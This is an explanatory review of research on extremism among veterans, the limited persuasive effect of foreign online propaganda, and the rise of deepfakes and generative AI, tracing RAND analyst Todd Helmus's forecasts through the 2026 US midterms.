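| Belief in the "great replacement", the conspiracy theory that elites are replacing white Americans with immigrants | about 29% | 34% |

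Veterans as a whole were no more extreme than other Americans and were less likely to support the named groups. The figures for veterans and other Americans on political violence are too close to distinguish. Marine Corps veterans showed more support for extremist groups and beliefs than veterans of any other service, but this finding is based on a fraction of an already modest sample.

The comparison is limited because the figures for the public came from other surveys, taken at other times. Small differences in wording can change the results of a question about violence by several percentage points. It would have been fairer to ask veterans and nonveterans the same questions in the same survey.

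The true figures could be higher because the survey relies on self-report. A veteran who supports an armed group may not admit it to a stranger, and someone who deeply distrusts institutions may refuse to take part at all. A larger sample would not solve this problem. The reported figures could also be too high, since 4 percent of this sample is about 40 people, and a handful who misread the question or answered as a joke would noticeably change the result.

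The survey's findings are a reason not to treat veterans as a suspect population. The absolute numbers are less reassuring, since the country has roughly 18 million veterans and 4 percent of them would be about 700,000 people. Very few of those people will ever hurt anyone. But extremist groups want veterans for their military training, as the former neo-Nazi leader Jeff Schoep had told the same three researchers, so a small number of recruits could matter much more than the average veteran's opinion.

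### Does foreign propaganda change minds?

A serious objection to the meme experiment is that most people hardly see this material in ordinary life, and those who do seem unmoved by it. The best evidence for this is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The Internet Research Agency was the Russian company that posed as ordinary Americans online. Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 US Twitter users more than once during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds.

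One percent of these users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to the Russian accounts. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed held about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median user's feed held none. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's policy views, polarization or votes.

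Helmus's experiment is consistent with this. His team showed the memes to all participants, which is the right way to learn how people react but doesn't measure how many would have come across them. The Russian posts mostly reached committed partisans. In the experiment, these were the people who liked memes they already agreed with, and their views can shift little further in the same direction.

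The evidence against persuasion has gaps. Eady and colleagues did not randomly assign exposure, and, as The Intercept (2023) pointed out, they did not examine Facebook, Instagram or the release of hacked Democratic Party material. *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) reports that users behaved differently after contact with Internet Research Agency accounts. It also cites an earlier study of 1,239 users, by Bail and colleagues, that found no change in opinions or votes. A before-and-after difference is weak evidence of influence, though, because people may contact political accounts when they are already becoming more political.

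In a talk summarizing the field in October 2025, Princeton political scientist Jacob Shapiro argued that people often overstate the impact of foreign influence operations, according to *Disinformation* (2025), a record of the talk by the British security research center CREST. He said that direct exposure in the United States is tiny, so any effect must come by some other route. Operatives in Russia use performance measures that inflate their success. He allowed that small, short-term effects were possible on less prominent issues, and noted that researchers have barely studied operations in conflict settings.

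Eleven months later, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), three researchers at Clemson University, published evidence of another route in *State-sponsored agenda setting*. They studied Storm-1516, a Russian-aligned campaign that invents stories, plants them online and pays influencers to spread them until real users repeat them unprompted. They examined 11 false stories, released between July 2023 and December 2024, which claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had bought luxuries. The stories' odd details made them easy to trace. For example, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the campaign did.

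For each story, they calculated what share of posts about Zelenskyy on X contained its keywords, week by week, and estimated:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + B₀Week0ᵢₜ + B₁Week1ᵢₜ + … + B₄Week4ᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the share for story i in week t, and aᵢ is that story's average share in the four weeks before its release. Each Week term equals 1 in its own week and 0 otherwise, so B₀ is the rise in the week of release, B₁ is the rise a week later, and so on. The last term, eᵢₜ, is the part of the share the model doesn't explain.

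The stories rose from almost nothing to an average of 7.5 percent of all posts about Zelenskyy in the first week, then fell to 1 percent in the second. At the average volume of 75,000 posts a day, 7.5 percent would be nearly 40,000 posts in a week. By the same approach, searches for the stories made up more than 5 percent of Google searches about him in the first week, 2.5 percent in the second and just under 1 percent in the third.

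Warren and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify 40,000 posts and test whether the stories had merely displaced other accusations. The share of posts linking Zelenskyy with corruption rose from 10 percent to about 17 percent in the week of release, so the stories had added to the total. Two people checked 299 of the posts and agreed with 87 percent of the model's corruption labels, but the model had found only 58 percent of the posts they would have labeled that way. It probably undercounts such posts, but the increase is real unless the model misses more of them in some weeks than in others.

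These effects are large, but they are effects on posts. The keyword count includes posts that debunked or mocked a story, as well as the paid influencers' own posts, so Russia paid directly for some of the 7.5 percent. The searches are harder to buy and are better evidence that the stories reached the public, though someone who looks up Zelenskyy and a Bugatti may be checking whether the story is true.

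Darren Linvill, one of the three researchers, accepts that the campaign may not have changed beliefs. He told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that the Russians were "trying to change the conversation". Politicians who see a topic everywhere may conclude that their supporters care about it, and act accordingly. Warren and colleagues cite research showing that legislators follow their supporters' concerns on Twitter, but they did not test whether these stories changed any legislator's position on Ukraine. They also argue that studies like Eady's can miss indirect influence. Eady's team counted retweets of Russian posts, but someone who heard a Russian story in a friend's own words would count as unexposed.

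The Clemson results don't contradict the evidence against direct persuasion, but they make that evidence a poor reason to dismiss foreign propaganda altogether. People can like a meme because it flatters an opinion they have held for years, and their beliefs can change without their liking or sharing anything. Users across a platform can also spend a week discussing an invented shopping trip without most of them changing their minds, but their attention still goes to a subject that Moscow chose.

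Helmus's experiment measured the emotions that memes aroused and what people said they would do next. If fewer people like and share a post, fewer others will probably see it, so labels and media literacy could plausibly help against a campaign such as Storm-1516. Testing that would mean tracking labeled and unlabeled posts through a real network, where one influencer with a million followers may have more effect than thousands of ordinary users who have learned to hesitate before sharing.

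## Deepfakes and generative AI as a security threat

*Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (Helmus, 2022) is a RAND primer for policymakers on fakes made with AI. Helmus's 2020 experiment had dealt with memes, which anyone can make from a picture and a caption. For the primer, he reviewed the literature and consulted 12 experts on disinformation, but ran no tests of his own. Parts of it aged quickly because RAND published it in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. Its predictions are specific enough to check against what has happened since.

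### Four kinds of fake media

The primer covers video, cloned voices, still images and text. Deepfake videos of the time came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has two programs, a generator that makes images from random noise and a discriminator that classifies each image as real or generated. The generator learns from each fake the discriminator detects, and after enough rounds its images look real.

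Criminals were already using cloned voices. The head of a British energy firm wired €220,000 to a Hungarian account because a caller, allegedly using voice-cloning software, sounded like his boss. AI-generated still images were mostly used as profile photos for fake accounts. One fake LinkedIn profile, for a "Katie Jones" at a Washington think tank, had a Trump administration official among its connections. Spies and propagandists like generated faces because, unlike stolen photographs, they can't be traced to a real person through a reverse image search.

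Helmus also looked at text generated by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. A bot using GPT-3 posted to a Reddit community once a minute for more than a week. He worried that such programs would let a foreign government mass-produce social media posts without the language mistakes that expose human operators, or bury an embarrassing story under invented ones.

The forecast about text has held up well. Ahmed (2026) writes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. The operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets, and some legitimate outlets published them.

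### Four harms and truth decay

Helmus took his list of the harms deepfakes could cause from the researcher Christoffer Waldemarsson. A fake released on the eve of a close election could change the result. Partisan fakes could deepen social divisions, and a fake that makes a police officer look violent or a judge look corrupt could lower trust in institutions. Fakes could also damage journalism, because people who know video can be forged may stop believing genuine footage.

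People with something to hide can exploit doubt about what is real by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the liar's dividend. The tactic predates widespread concern about deepfakes. As president, Donald Trump began claiming that the *Access Hollywood* tape, a real recording of him, was fake.

In the primer, Helmus argued that Americans were especially vulnerable because of what RAND calls truth decay, the declining role of facts and analysis in public life. His colleagues Jennifer Kavanagh and Michael Rich had described it in 2018 as four trends: more disagreement about facts, a blurred line between fact and opinion, more opinion relative to fact, and less trust in sources that people used to respect. By November 2022 he was also arguing that deepfakes contribute directly to truth decay, according to SMA's *Artificial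 Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (2022), a summary of his briefing to a Pentagon analysis program.

Helmus had little research to draw on. A systematic review had found only 21 studies that tested deepfakes on real users. In one of the largest experiments, with more than 7,000 participants, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe an event had happened if they saw a fake video of it than if they read about it, but the videos had only small effects on attitudes. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found that a deepfake was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to mislead them, and that this uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. These findings support Helmus's worry about trust better than his worry about a stolen election.

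Deepfake technology was already harming women. The DeepNude site turned ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes, and other software could put a chosen face on a pornographic actor's body. Helmus treated this partly as a security problem because such videos could be used to humiliate or blackmail candidates, journalists and intelligence officers. Pornography is still the most common use of the technology, making up 98 percent of deepfake videos online, according to *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026). "Nudification" apps require no technical skill, according to New America's *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*.

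None of the primer's closing recommendations deals specifically with this harm. Most of them would help viewers tell real footage from fake, but a pornographic deepfake can humiliate its victim even when everyone knows it is fake.

### Why political deepfakes were rare in 2022

No deepfake upended the 2020 US election, though some commentators had expected one to. To explain why, Helmus drew mainly on a 2020 assessment by Tim Hwang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

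One reason was that simple edits were good enough. A video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, slowed down to make her seem drunk, went viral among people who already disliked her. A good deepfake took far more work. Helmus's example was a series of 2021 TikTok videos that appeared to show Tom Cruise. The makers needed many hours of real footage, an actor who could imitate Cruise, two months to train the models, and two graphics processors that cost at least $5,795 each. They also checked the result frame by frame. One of the videos had more than 16.1 million views by April 2022.

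A government planning such a fake had to start months ahead and hope that the fake would still be relevant when it was finished. It needed thousands of images of its target, which are easy to find for a film star but not for an intelligence agent. It also risked being identified and punished. Helmus expected these limits to fade and predicted that people would one day make highly realistic deepfakes with only a phone app.

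Most of the limits are gone. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues write that users can now make highly realistic videos of real people quickly, easily and anonymously. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026. Ahmed, a researcher there, reports that every tool produced convincing false election content, including an image of a raid on a voter registration drive that never happened. Several of the tools, such as Gemini and ChatGPT, are available as phone apps, so the prediction has come true at least for still images, and probably for video. Cheap edits still work, but their price advantage over AI-generated content is now much smaller.

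Forgers also have less need for footage of the person they want to discredit, partly because they can fake a witness instead. On October 20, 2026, two weeks before the midterms, a video appeared in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that the supposed student used the name of a real man, who says he is not the person in the video.

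The risk of exposure remains, but it deters less than Helmus hoped. Researchers soon linked the video to Storm-1516, the Russian-aligned campaign behind the invented stories about Zelenskyy's shopping. In 2024, the group had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers had exposed the group then too, but it returned with this video.

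### Detection

Detection was the first of five responses that Helmus reviewed, and he thought it favored the forger. A GAN already contains a detector, so its generator is trained from the start to evade one. Forgers can also learn what to fix from any new clue that researchers publish. In 2018, researchers reported that people in deepfakes did not blink at a normal rate, and deepfake makers corrected this within weeks.

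He also cited his RAND colleague Christian Johnson, who argued that there is a mathematical limit to what any detector can do. Suppose, for example, that 90 percent of real videos show normal blinking and only 10 percent of fakes do. A detector that checks only for blinking will be right 90 percent of the time on an equal mix of real and fake videos. If forgers improve until 90 percent of fakes blink normally, the same detector will be right half the time, no better than a coin toss. A better detector can look for other clues, but no clues remain once fakes match real footage in every measurable way.

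Helmus's figures on detector accuracy came from a Facebook competition with more than 2,000 entrants, whose results appeared in 2020. Detectors were 82 percent accurate on a public set of deepfakes but only 65 percent accurate on examples entrants had not seen. That lower accuracy would produce many false alarms when fakes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, and a detector is right 65 percent of the time on both fake and genuine videos, it will catch 65 fakes and wrongly flag 3,465 genuine videos.

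Those figures are now out of date, and so is some of the technology. *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity* (Chandra, 2024) explains that image generation has moved from GANs to diffusion models. Diffusion models learn by adding noise to training images and then removing it, so unlike GANs they have no built-in detector. But forgers can still test their work against any detector they can obtain, and the mathematical limit applies to every method.

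In a recent Brennan Center test, most chatbots failed to recognize AI-generated fake images, even ones they had generated themselves. The test didn't measure how well specialized detection software performs, but a voter checking a picture is more likely to have access to a chatbot than to a forensic laboratory.

Helmus recommended more investment in detection, including a "deepfake zoo" of known fakes for training detectors. He also wanted "radioactive" training data, meaning footage with invisible changes that leave a recognizable mark on the output of any model trained on it. He suggested that the government might keep its best detectors from the public so that forgers could not practice against them. Yet he also ranked access to high-quality detectors near the top of journalists' needs. A detector becomes harder to keep from forgers as more newsrooms get it, and he did not say how to choose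 between the two aims.

### Provenance

Another approach is to use a provenance system to certify what is real. The Content Authenticity Initiative, whose members include Adobe and the New York Times, had developed a secure mode for phone cameras. The phone computes a code called a hash from the image file and signs it. Any later change to the image produces a different hash, which no longer matches the signature. Viewers can click an icon to see when and where the photograph was taken and how it has been edited. In January 2022 a related coalition, C2PA, released common technical standards, and Helmus urged governments and companies to promote their use.

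He noted that the system's main weakness is that it works only if the photographer has turned it on. Until most cameras make these records, most genuine footage will lack one, so a missing record doesn't prove that the footage is fake.

Lawmakers have since applied the idea to fakes as well. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to supply provenance data for the images they generate and to offer the public free detection tools. When Ahmed and his colleagues repeated their test after the law took effect, the chatbots still failed to recognize AI-generated images. Gemini had also dropped the visible watermark it put on its images in the spring.

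### Laws, fact-checkers and media literacy

Helmus expected little from regulation. A 2019 Texas law banned deepfakes meant to influence an election within 30 days of the vote, and California had a similar 60-day ban. He pointed out that such laws give little protection against people in other countries and may violate constitutional free speech rights. The Talarico video appeared in Texas within the 30-day window, and researchers traced it to a Russian group that Texas prosecutors are unlikely to reach.

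Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, a review published after the midterms, that no federal law yet covers AI in elections. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) found that many AI-generated campaign ads carry no disclosure because state laws differ so much. Legislators have paid more attention to sexual deepfakes. In a white paper on AI-made intimate images, Rochman (2025) called the laws fragmented but saw promise in the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act and DEFIANCE Act.

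Open-source verification means checking footage with tools that anyone can use. The best known is reverse image search, which shows where a picture has appeared before. It is good at exposing old or edited footage, but it struggles with wholly generated images because they have no earlier original to find, which Helmus gave as the reason propagandists like them. He wanted the government and technology companies to pay for better tools, such as a reverse search for video, and to train journalists to use them.

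The fifth response was media literacy, which his own 2020 experiment had tested with mixed results. He cited a randomized study by Yoori Hwang and colleagues, who found that general media literacy lessons protected people against deepfakes at least as well as lessons about deepfakes. Schools would therefore not need a new course for each new kind of fake.

Helmus thought that teachers might eventually have to "sow mistrust" in video that lacks a provenance record, though he accepted that this would erode people's faith in video generally. It would also increase the liar's dividend. For example, if a citizen filmed police violence on an old phone, the video would have no provenance record, and an official could dismiss it as fake by pointing out that people are taught to distrust such video.

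He also recommended that the United States run wargames on how adversaries decide whether to use deepfakes, work out how to deter them, and collect intelligence that would give early warning. At least in elections, the federal government has since moved in the opposite direction. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that it has cut back training and free security services for election officials and withdrawn its support for sharing information about threats.

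### From deepfakes to generative AI

Helmus's views changed as the technology developed. In the November 2022 briefing, he still said that high-quality deepfakes cost thousands of dollars and took months to make, and that one planned at least two months ahead could strongly affect an election. But he also mentioned DALL-E, an OpenAI program that makes convincing images from a line of text.

Helmus spoke to the NATO DEEP Dive podcast, apparently in March 2023, just after fake pictures of Trump being arrested had spread across social media. He now considered AI-generated text and images good enough for propaganda, while face-swapped video still took at least two months of hard work. He added a new category, synthetic presenters, which looked fake but cost less than actors. Chinese propagandists had used them as news anchors.

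Helmus was almost certain that Americans would use fake content against each other in elections. He found foreign governments harder to predict, because they would have to weigh the diplomatic consequences of getting caught. He hoped that the big AI companies would regulate themselves but doubted that this would stop anyone else, since the technology was already available.

When the host, Sajjan Gohel, asked what else about technology worried him, Helmus described propaganda campaigns that run themselves, with one computer managing any number of accounts. He didn't think anyone could do this yet. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) gives more modest examples, in which Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and a former editor at Russia's Sputnik Moldova used it to write large numbers of articles. Helmus appears to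 have made no public statement on AI risks beyond misuse, such as AI systems escaping human control.

In April 2024, Helmus and Bilva Chandra widened the subject again in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Threats to Information Integrity and Potential Policy Responses*. They reviewed the threats that generative AI poses to trustworthy information, including both unwitting misuse and deliberate deception. They were concerned about elections, violent groups and other dangerous nonstate actors, and the spread of misinformation and disinformation.

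The primer had ended with five recommendations. This paper summarized the strengths and limitations of the main policy proposals and deliberately recommended none of them. RAND's abstract oversells the paper by describing its solutions as "tangible and detailed." Making no recommendation makes the paper a safer guide to the options, but less useful to an official who has to choose one.

### The 2026 midterms

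Helmus was right about domestic politics. Tuquero (2026) reported in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* that a conservative nonprofit ran AI-generated ads against Talarico months before the Russian video appeared. By October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an explainer from Xinhua, China's state news agency. That is an average of more than $600,000 per ad, so although making a fake may be cheap, campaigns still spend heavily to show one to voters.

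The Russian video got a large audience without that kind of budget. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The next morning, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked them about it. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter.

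This failure was surprising because chatbots had done well on other election falsehoods. All six that the Brennan Center tested refused to endorse claims about rigged machines and mass voter fraud, even when pressed. That is probably because those claims are years old and the web is full of rebuttals, while a day-old accusation has none. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, calls this gap a data void in her article for the Council on Foreign Relations, and says it is unclear whether the Russians were targeting chatbots or just got lucky.

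Helmus had written about AI mainly as a way to make propaganda. He came closest to this problem when he warned that fake articles could crowd real coverage out of search results. A chatbot's answer may do more damage than a bad search result, because the user sees a single reply in a neutral voice instead of a list of sources to compare.

Few people may have seen those answers. A Pew survey cited by Bode and Groome found that only 8 percent of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the election. But AI Overview appears in ordinary Google searches, whether or not the user wants it. In a political consultants' survey reported by Xinhua, about two in five voters had received election details from an AI search summary.

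Nobody knows whether any of this changed votes. Talarico won despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and Javaid (2026) reported similar results more widely in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The worst case Helmus had imagined, in which a late fake makes a candidate lose the election, did not happen to Talarico. The fakes may still have had a smaller effect, since his margin without them is unknown. DiResta likewise finds that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains uncertain, as it did in earlier research on Russian trolls.

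There is even less evidence on the liar's dividend. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports that experts feared voters would start to doubt what was real, but these fears don't establish that voters do. Some of the doubt could come from the warnings themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarm about AI and elections could reduce trust in democracy.
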